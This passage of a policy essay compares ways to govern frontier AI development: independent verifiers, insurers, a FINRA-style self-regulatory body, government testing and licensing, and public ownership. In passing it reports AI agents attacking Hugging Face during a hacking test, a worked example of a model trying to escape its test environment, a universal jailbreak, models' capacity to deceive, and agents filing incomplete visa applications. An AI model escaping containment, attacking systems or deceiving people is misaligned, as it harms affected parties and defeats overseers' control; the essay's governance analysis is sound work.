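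Developers would also choose their insurers, and the cheapest quote may come from whichever insurer has most underestimated the risk. Unlike a lenient IVO, that insurer would eventually lose money for its mistake, but perhaps only after the damage was done. Insurance also fits badly with Ball's proposal, because if developers are not liable when customers misuse their models, their insurers owe nothing for that misuse and have no reason to check for it.

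### When a developer ignores the verifier

An embedded evaluator can put pressure on a developer mainly through publicity. If Anthropic ignored a warning from METR, METR could publish the warning, complain about any redactions and leave, but it could not stop a training run. METR applied some of this pressure in its May review, where it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report and promised to publish another review if the changes materially affected its opinion.

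If developers had agreed to pace their work, each developer's rivals would be among the most important readers of an evaluator's reports. From a credible report that one company was racing, the others would learn that they no longer had to hold back. Fear of this might deter a company from cheating, but if it did not, the report could start the race they had all hoped to avoid.

Published findings can also reach officials who have more power to act. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a case, an evaluator's report could provide evidence that officials would struggle to gather themselves, if the developer had not redacted it.

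A voluntary IVO can refuse to certify a developer, which then loses its legal protection but may carry on as before. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would report to federal overseers, who might then act against the developer. An insurer could raise the premium or cancel the policy. A developer whose policy was cancelled would have to stop if the law prohibited frontier development without insurance and no other insurer would cover it.

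## An industry-funded standards body under government supervision

Some lawmakers and companies want an overseer that developers cannot ignore, but they doubt that a government agency could understand the technology well enough to do this alone. One compromise is a *self-regulatory organization* (SRO), a private body that an industry funds and a government agency supervises. It writes rules for the industry's companies and punishes those that break them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. By July 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary had each backed something similar for AI.

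### How FINRA works

Mark Thomas, who proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April, describes the model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Brokers must belong to FINRA, so they cannot leave when they dislike a rule. The industry funds FINRA, whose rules have the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" those rules. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

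The North American Electric Reliability Corporation does similar work for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission can order it to propose a standard on a particular subject but, according to Thomas, cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, could write the missing rule itself. That power would matter a great deal in AI, where the standards body's members might prefer no rule about pace.

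Thomas thinks an SRO could write rules faster than an agency and pay engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could give an agency the same freedoms, but says it never has. The president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, also could not dismiss an SRO's board. But under American constitutional law, a private body cannot make binding rules by itself, so the government supervisor would have to approve each one.

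### The versions for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposes a *frontier AI regulatory organization* (FARO). Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed his own standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His plan differs from Google's in what the body would examine.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Thomas's SRO |
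|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Companies whose models pass a capability threshold | Companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
| What it checks | At first, whether a company follows its own safety framework | The model, up to 30 days before release | The model, and the company's practices from training onwards |
| Who supervises | Possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | The federal government | A new agency within the Commerce Department |
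| When it becomes compulsory | As the body adopts common standards | Once the tests prove reliable | When Congress passes a law |

The FARO's early audits would be procedural. An auditor would visit once a year and use a standard set of documents to check whether the company had done what its published framework promised. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass easily, and Stelling and colleagues had found the published frameworks weak. Google wants later audits to test compliance with common standards, which the FARO would first have to write.

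The body Hassabis proposes would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Developers would submit models voluntarily until the tests proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

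In July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger say in the safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organizations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group in the Commerce Department that already tests models.

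Thomas proposes funding the SRO through a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million, and a hundred engineers at $1 million each would use half of that. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the rate. Under this plan, no developer could deprive the SRO of funds by withholding fees, and companies that run foreign or open models on American computers would also contribute.

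### One contested model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the SRO allows a model to try to leave its test environment in at most 1% of runs. The SRO's technical staff designed the test, and its enforcement staff, a separate group in Thomas's proposal, run it 200 times. The model tries to leave in three runs, or 1.5%, so the developer is not allowed to deploy it, even for its own staff.

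The developer replies that this was bad luck, and it could be right. A model that tries to escape in 0.5% of runs has about an 8% chance of doing so at least three times in 200. Thomas wants most disputes to end in a settlement that fixes the problem, and mentions extra testing for borderline models. If the two sides agree to 2,000 new runs, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has well under a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

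Now suppose the model tries to escape 30 times in those runs. The developer says the test is unrealistic and refuses to settle, so the case goes to formal adjudication. If the developer loses, it can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. If it deploys the model in the meantime, the supervisor can suspend the model or impose a large fine. The SRO itself would mostly use lighter sanctions, such as stricter monitoring.

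Thomas does not say whether the developer may use the model while it appeals. If each of the three appeals took two months, the case would last half a year, and the followers may be only about four months behind the leaders. A developer barred from using its model would therefore have a strong reason to settle even if it was right. But if it could use the model, the model might cause harm before the court ruled. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, wrongly delaying its use is probably better than wrongly allowing it.

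The developer's competitors would also help elect some of the governors who hear its appeal, and a competitor gains from every month of delay. The SRO could reduce this problem by excluding industry governors from these appeals.

Repeating a test also cannot settle whether it measures the right thing, and lawyers can argue for a long time over a result that scientists do not trust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards.

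### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have meanwhile been planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September 2026. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

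They had wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The White House then told the three companies to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved. Bessent told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

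Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for auditors. Much of this would be useful. For instance, the White House Accord requires each signer to hire an outside auditor but does not define who is qualified. The working group disagreed about whether the Authority should also test models itself, since some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

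The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR. She is well qualified, but would be advising the body that decides whether organisations like hers may audit developers. Unnamed sources provided the names, and the companies had not yet approached some of the candidates.

By early December, no reliable report of a launch had appeared, although the companies' target date had not yet passed. There was also no sign of a government supervisor. Tam's *United States*, a summary from late November, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and led by industry, with compulsory proposals still in Congress. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around early February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).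 But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its task as working out how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, which would not require a new regulator.

### What the companies lose without a supervisor

A standards body without a supervisor cannot make anyone join. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models become capable enough. Meta could refuse to join, and a slowdown organised through the Authority would then last only until companies outside it caught up.

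Sanctions are also a problem. The Authority's enforcement powers had not been set out when Stan (2026) described the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Authority could expel a member, but the company could go on selling its models, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA cannot lawfully do business with the public. Members could agree by contract to pay fines and leave deposits to cover them. Fines might deter members from cheating, but they would also give companies a reason not to sign.

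The same contracts would increase the antitrust risk, because three competitors would be deciding which models are safe enough to sell. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until it does, he suggests the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would give developers antitrust protection while they set up a provisional SRO. CAISI could approve the SRO's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could limit their purchases to companies that followed them. This would restore the antitrust protection and some of the pressure to join, but it would work only if the president wanted such a body.

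Members would also have little reason to keep improving the rules. Thomas expects an SRO to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless someone pushes it. The supervisor in his proposal could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. The Authority's members would face only public criticism and possible action by Congress.

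Still, the Authority's common tests and prompt reporting of incidents would help build trust among companies that want to pace their development, though they would not stop a company that gains by cheating.

### Would the incumbents shut out their rivals?

An SRO gives the leading companies a formal role in writing the rules their future competitors must obey. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier asked Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, whether the FARO was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker replied that standards must develop as fast as the technology, which requires people at the cutting edge. That is a good reason to involve the companies' experts, but it does not explain why the companies would write fair rules.

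An incumbent could use costly rules to hold back smaller competitors without banning them. Suppose a new rule requires tests that cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Thomas answers that these costs are tiny compared with the cost of the computing needed to train a frontier model, and that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations. Hassabis would also exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. This mostly resolves the concern for small companies, but less so for a company about to reach the frontier, because the rules would begin to apply just as it became a serious competitor.

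Much then depends on who sets the threshold. Hassabis would leave that to the standards body, and Google would leave it to either the FARO or a government standards institute. Thomas would give it to the supervisor because incumbents would have an interest in where the threshold falls, and his arrangement is safer. Both Thomas and Google treat the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as temporary, since it measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do.

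All three plans put independent members on the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of two or three. A majority that small is fragile, because if the 10 industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to pass a rule and one to block a rule with a tie. Thomas would have all member developers elect the industry governors instead of giving each company a seat, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that favours it. But elections would not stop the big developers from agreeing on a rule that hurts a newcomer.

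Thomas's method of choosing independent governors also gives the industry considerable power. Each candidate would need a majority of both the industry governors and the independent governors already in office. With 10 industry governors, any five could block a candidate. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, and the rule would probably produce them, but it might also exclude the people most willing to annoy the industry. The supervisor could veto a candidate who was too friendly to industry but could not appoint a tougher one.

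Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the SRO, write the rules for companies that deploy open models, so that the makers of closed models could not write rules for their open competitors. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. A company could deploy an open model only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Cloud providers could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified it, and foreign developers would have no vote on any of these rules.

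Even fair rules could burden open models more than closed ones. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair or withdraw it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Stricter testing of open models before release is therefore reasonable. This helps OpenAI and Anthropic, which does not show that they wrote the rule for that purpose. But because they benefit, somebody without a commercial interest should decide how strict the testing must be.

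Capture can also make rules too lenient for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations, like Weil, compares industry funding to how credit-rating agencies are paid. It also reports concerns about "composition drift" on FINRA's board, where public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually pays less attention to the public. It proposes using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy reduces any one company's influence over the budget, but the industry as a whole could still lobby Congress for a low rate.

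Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises a different worry, that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would focus on national security and public safety, and Google would leave jobs, privacy and children's safety mainly to existing or amended laws. That division may be sensible, but Google has an obvious interest in it because it sells AI to billions of people.

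Government control has risks too. Frazier said in *Scaling Laws* that the SEC has tightened its control over FINRA over the years, and asked whether an AI version would become another slow agency. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes. These limits would protect the SRO from government meddling, but would also give developers more ways to delay rules they disliked.

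Most defences against capture need a supervisor or a law. The Authority could still appoint independent directors, but its founders would choose them and could change the arrangement later. The objection that incumbents would write their own rules is therefore much stronger against the body they are planning than against the one they first asked for.

### Can a review of releases control the pace of development?

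Hassabis's 30-day review would delay customers' access to each model without necessarily slowing research, because the developer can train its next model while it waits. A developer that finishes a model every four months would still release one every four months, each a month later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between building a capability and deploying it makes secret racing more attractive, because rivals take longer to notice. The standards body could offset this by telling rivals what it had seen, though the developer would regard much of that as a trade secret.

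Reviews could still slow development indirectly. A company that fails one loses sales until it fixes the problem, so companies have a reason to assign more people to safety beforehand. This pressure is strongest on companies that need revenue from each new model. It would be weak if recursive self-improvement made a model more valuable inside the company than on the market, since a developer could then withhold its best model from sale and use it to build the next one.

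Thomas partly closes that gap by requiring models to pass even if only their developer will use them. But this still leaves out models in training or under test, which have not been deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, the kind of test a safety review requires. A rule about deployment would not have stopped them, but a rule about how securely developers must run such tests might have. Thomas's auditors could check compliance with that second rule, since they would examine training as well as finished models.

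An SRO could do more than review releases. FINRA examines how brokers treat their customers from day to day, and the electricity body's standards cover how companies plan and run the grid. An AI SRO could impose the same limits as a pacing agreement, such as checkpoints during training, but it would then need inspectors inside the companies throughout development. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and having inspectors inside the companies would increase that risk.

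Someone would also have to decide that a slowdown was necessary. Hassabis says the body he proposes could coordinate one among the developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide this or what would happen to a company that refused. Under Thomas's design, the SRO could propose a limit on training, and the supervisor would have to approve it. The industry governors might support a limit if their companies wanted to slow down but did not trust one another. If the industry governors opposed it, the independent governors would have to vote for it almost unanimously, or the supervisor would have to demand the rule. Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

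## Government testing, government licensing and public ownership

If an industry body can slow development only when its government supervisor agrees, the government could do the job directly. It could employ people to test AI models, require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, or own the laboratories that build them. A state can do any of these without the others, though critics and supporters often group them together as government control. Britain tests models that it has no legal power to stop. The European Commission can order a model off the market without owning its developer, and a state that owned its developers could still race other countries to build more advanced AI.

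### Two institutes that rely on consent

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the ministry for science and technology, both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes. No statute requires developers to give either institute a model.

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, which by May 2026 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Hatheway objects that CAISI mostly studies national security threats and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence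 Act* reports.

Voluntary access can still produce useful findings. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that the British institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a *universal jailbreak* (a way past a model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request) and published the result. But OpenAI could have refused the test, and developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to refuse. The institute also could not have delayed the launch.

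The usual objection to giving such institutes more work is that governments lack the expertise. Hatheway notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. The British institute nevertheless had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, some of them from leading developers. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine. The shortage of experts may even support her view, because competing verifiers would all need the same rare specialists.

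### Power to block a release

Proposals for stronger oversight predate the alarms of 2026. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for compulsory testing, but the plans differ on whether the government could stop a release.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. If five developers each finished three models a year and CAISI could test only ten of the 15, a third would reach the public untested. A president who disliked the rule could also weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget.

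Khan also warns that developers could be free of state rules years before working federal ones apply. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on frontier safety, such as California's, which already carries penalties. Congress could do that in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests.

Amodei's plan, in Anthropic's essay of 10 June, would let the government block or reverse the release of an AI model. A government agency or a licensed private organisation would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The plan follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the company's ideas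 went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The FAA's record on this point is mixed. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. An AI agency would face the same pressure to rely on developers' staff. Khan notes that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop methods with the companies it measures.

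A Townhall column, most of which its author says Claude wrote, offers another aviation regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, as a warning. In 40 years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier (major airline). But the Board controlled airlines' routes and fares, while the FAA decides whether aircraft are safe. Amodei would limit the blocking power to his four dangers, which keeps it closer to the FAA's. A regulator that capped the pace of training would restrict output, as the Board did, so the warning applies more strongly to pacing than to safety tests.

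American officials have already informally influenced at least one release. Gadinis writes that Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July, after the federal government approved. (According to Amodei, the restriction ended in June.) Informal approval is quick, and it may have been sensible here. But when officials and one company decide in private, the next company has no standard to meet, and the public can't examine the reasons for the decision.

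### The Sanders bill and the European Commission

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September, would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

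Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

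Superintelligence would remain illegal after the pause. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, a definition a prosecutor might have applied to models already on sale. The bill as introduced instead defines it as AI that can beat humans in most domains, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. But the bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. Current models can deceive humans, so the department would have to decide how much deception counts, and a strict reading could prohibit most of the industry's products.

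The condition for ending the pause is also risky. A president who wanted to stop AI could leave the department short of staff for years, and one who wanted to win the AI race could quickly fill it with sympathetic officials and issue lenient rules. A staff shortage would block new models under this bill, whereas it would lead to untested releases under OpenAI's plan.

Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar acknowledges that others in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill was still in committee after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January,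 and Trump could veto it.

The European Commission has had some comparable powers since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, but companies don't need approval to release them.

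| | Can the government stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI at present | No | No |
| OpenAI's plan | No, though testing is compulsory | No |
| Amodei's June plan | Yes, if tests show an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | No |
| Sanders bill | Yes, and nothing advanced goes out without approval | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but within the EU only | No |

The last column matters most for pacing. A developer that the Commission barred from Europe could keep training in the United States and selling everywhere else. The Act also largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, which are the models that would drive recursive self-improvement.

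### Political control of an overseer

An agency with any of these powers would be only as strict as the officials who ran it. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal unless they had neglected or abused their office, but the Supreme Court removed that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. He includes Sanders's department and an office proposed by the Senate majority leader, John Thune, that could block releases. A president could always dismiss cabinet secretaries, so the ruling changes little for Sanders's plan, but it prevents Congress from making the department more independent by protecting its head from dismissal.

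Political control could make an overseer too lenient or too harsh. A president might approve a friendly company's model too easily, or delay the model of a company that had criticised him. Amodei asks for protections against favouritism. To protect developers from unfair refusals, Congress could list the grounds for a refusal, require written reasons and let the company appeal to a court. Legal safeguards would do much less to protect the public from unsafe approvals, because courts seldom force an agency to act against someone.

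Gadinis would avoid the problem by having an independent board write the standards and outside auditors check compliance. His precedent is accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, and he says it was "a club" for its first 25 years. The American securities regulator refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board separate from the industry that paid for it, and its members became full-time and left their firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

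A standards board like the one for accounting is a good way to keep a president from writing the rules. But accounting standards depend on regulators to enforce them, and an American AI regulator would still work for the president. Accounting rules also cover how companies report their business and don't limit how fast they expand. A similar board for AI could define an adequate safety test, but it would need another body's authority to impose a slowdown.

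Trump's task force shows how much government oversight of AI depends on appointments. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton says the public wants to see government as "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He is considering mandatory incident reports, citing Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

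So far the task force studies AI and makes recommendations. It first met on 15 October, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the task force has no enforcement powers. David Sacks, who has called fears about AI a panic, leads its study of the risks. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote one of the bills on licensed verifiers, complained that it lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

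The government is also a customer. Clayton runs the intelligence agencies, and Emil Michael, who heads the task force's committee on incident reporting, is in charge of technology at the Pentagon. These officials have the security clearances and technical knowledge that oversight requires. But if they learn that a new model can break into almost any computer, they may want to use it against other countries, and delaying it would conflict with their main job. Someone who has no use for the model should have a say in judging whether it is safe.

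### The argument for ownership in 1946

Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than blocking a release. The classic proposal for controlling such materials is the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for it, but a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the work. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. They wanted to stop countries from building atomic bombs while still letting the world use atomic energy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

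1. Producing atomic power and producing bombs require the same raw materials and many of the same plants.
2. If countries own these plants and merely promise not to make bombs, inspectors must detect a change of purpose in work that is otherwise legal.
3. Inspectors would often fail, partly because able scientists prefer research to policing and the inspectors would fall behind the people they watched.
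4. Countries would suspect one another of cheating, and each would prepare to build bombs in case the others did.
5. An international authority should therefore own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to individual countries.

Inspectors would still be needed, but their work would be much simpler, because any uranium plant outside the authority's control would be a violation and they wouldn't have to prove what it was for. The authority would do research as well as policing, so it could attract good scientists. It would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, the rest of the world would be alerted and would still have the others.

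Safe and dangerous work overlap at least as much in AI. The same training run can make a model a better programmer and a better hacker. Purpose is also hard to judge, for example when a developer claims that half of a run was safety research. The analogy is strongest here, because a rule that only a public authority could carry out runs above a certain size would make any other run of that size a breach, whatever its stated purpose.

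The claim that inspectors will fail is less convincing. The consultants were too pessimistic about nuclear inspection. Dozens of countries have since run reactors under international inspection without building bombs, although Iraq and North Korea evaded the inspectors for a time. AI inspectors could also work inside the laboratories every day, and might eventually have hardware that records what a training run did. Their hardest problem is speed, because a developer might gain a large lead in months, while a country needs years to turn a civilian nuclear programme into an arsenal.

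Ownership also depends on controlling something scarce. Uranium comes from a limited number of mines, and nobody can copy it. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so an authority could buy the future supply, but private companies already own huge numbers of them. Model weights are harder to control because a thief can copy them. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so an authority that owned every large data centre would have to keep lowering the size threshold for ownership.

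The consultants wanted an international owner because they were trying to remove the danger of rivalry between countries. If the US government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, that rivalry would remain, and Chinese leaders might reasonably see the takeover as the start of a military programme and speed up their own AI development. The consultants' 1946 argument therefore gives little support to national ownership by itself. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report, so nobody has tested the international version.

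### Publicly owned laboratories

The United States adopted public ownership at home with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that made it. Universities and companies ran the commission's laboratories under contract, and most of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories still work this way.

An AI laboratory could work the same way. The government would own the chips and the weights, and a company such as Anthropic would run the laboratory for a fixed fee. Its staff would not be civil servants, so the company could pay them industry salaries. The contractor would have much less to gain from finishing first, because it would have no shares rising in value and no customers to win. The government could also end a dangerous training run without going to court.

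The nuclear laboratories show that removing profit does not remove competition. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, largely because supporters thought that Los Alamos needed a rival. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. After years of complaints that the two duties conflicted, Congress separated them in 1974. A government that owned its AI laboratories would also need an overseer outside them, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the same president would control both the laboratories and the overseer.

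Some proposals for a national AI project are intended to speed up development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have instead proposed a bill motivated by safety. It would require developers to disclose a model's data, weights and architecture to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. The programme, in the Energy Department, would also draw up a plan for permanent oversight, and the 2025 text of the bill lists nationalisation as an option for it to consider.

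The most serious objection to nationalisation is the power it would give the people in charge. In his June essay, Amodei warns that a government could use automated drones to carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, or use AI to infer the private details of every citizen's life. A state that owned the best models would not have to buy these abilities from a company that could refuse to sell them. Private ownership carries a similar danger if recursive self-improvement puts one company far ahead of everyone else, including the government meant to regulate it. In either case, it would help to split control, for instance by requiring a court or a committee of Congress to approve certain uses, but these limits have to be in place before anyone is powerful enough to ignore them.

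### A public share in the developers

Sanders has also proposed a milder form of public ownership. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Critics told the outlet that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

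Sanders presents the fund as a way to share wealth, but it could also affect whether companies race, because the same owner would hold half of every large rival. In the two-developer game, a company that races while its rival paces gains 1, but the rival loses 3. Suppose A's managers value each unit of B's profit at a fraction w of a unit of their own. If B paces, pacing is worth 3 + 3w to them and racing is worth 4. If B races, pacing is worth 4w and racing is worth 1 + w. In both cases, they do better by pacing if w is more than one-third.

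The public fund would value both companies' profits equally, while A's private shareholders, if they owned nothing else, would care only about A's. Managers who gave these two halves of their shareholders equal weight would set w at one-half, which on these numbers is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma without an inspector or a fine. Partial public ownership would achieve this by weakening competition, which is normally an objection to common ownership.

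The calculation assumes that the fund has votes and uses them, and that the companies would earn more by pacing together than by racing together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies prefer a joint race when the hazard is low, and a fund that sought only the highest return would too. This fund would be under pressure to seek the highest return, because a slowdown would threaten a payment to every voter. Paying $1,000 a year to about 340 million people would cost some $340 billion, or nearly 5% of the fund's value. OpenAI and Anthropic have no annual profits, so much of the money would have to come from larger companies or from selling shares.

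Congress could reduce that pressure by instructing the fund to put safety ahead of returns, or by paying citizens a fixed amount from general taxation. Under either policy, the companies the fund controlled would still have the same reason to race against foreign rivals, such as Chinese developers, because an American fund would own no part of them.

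## An arbiter between rival states

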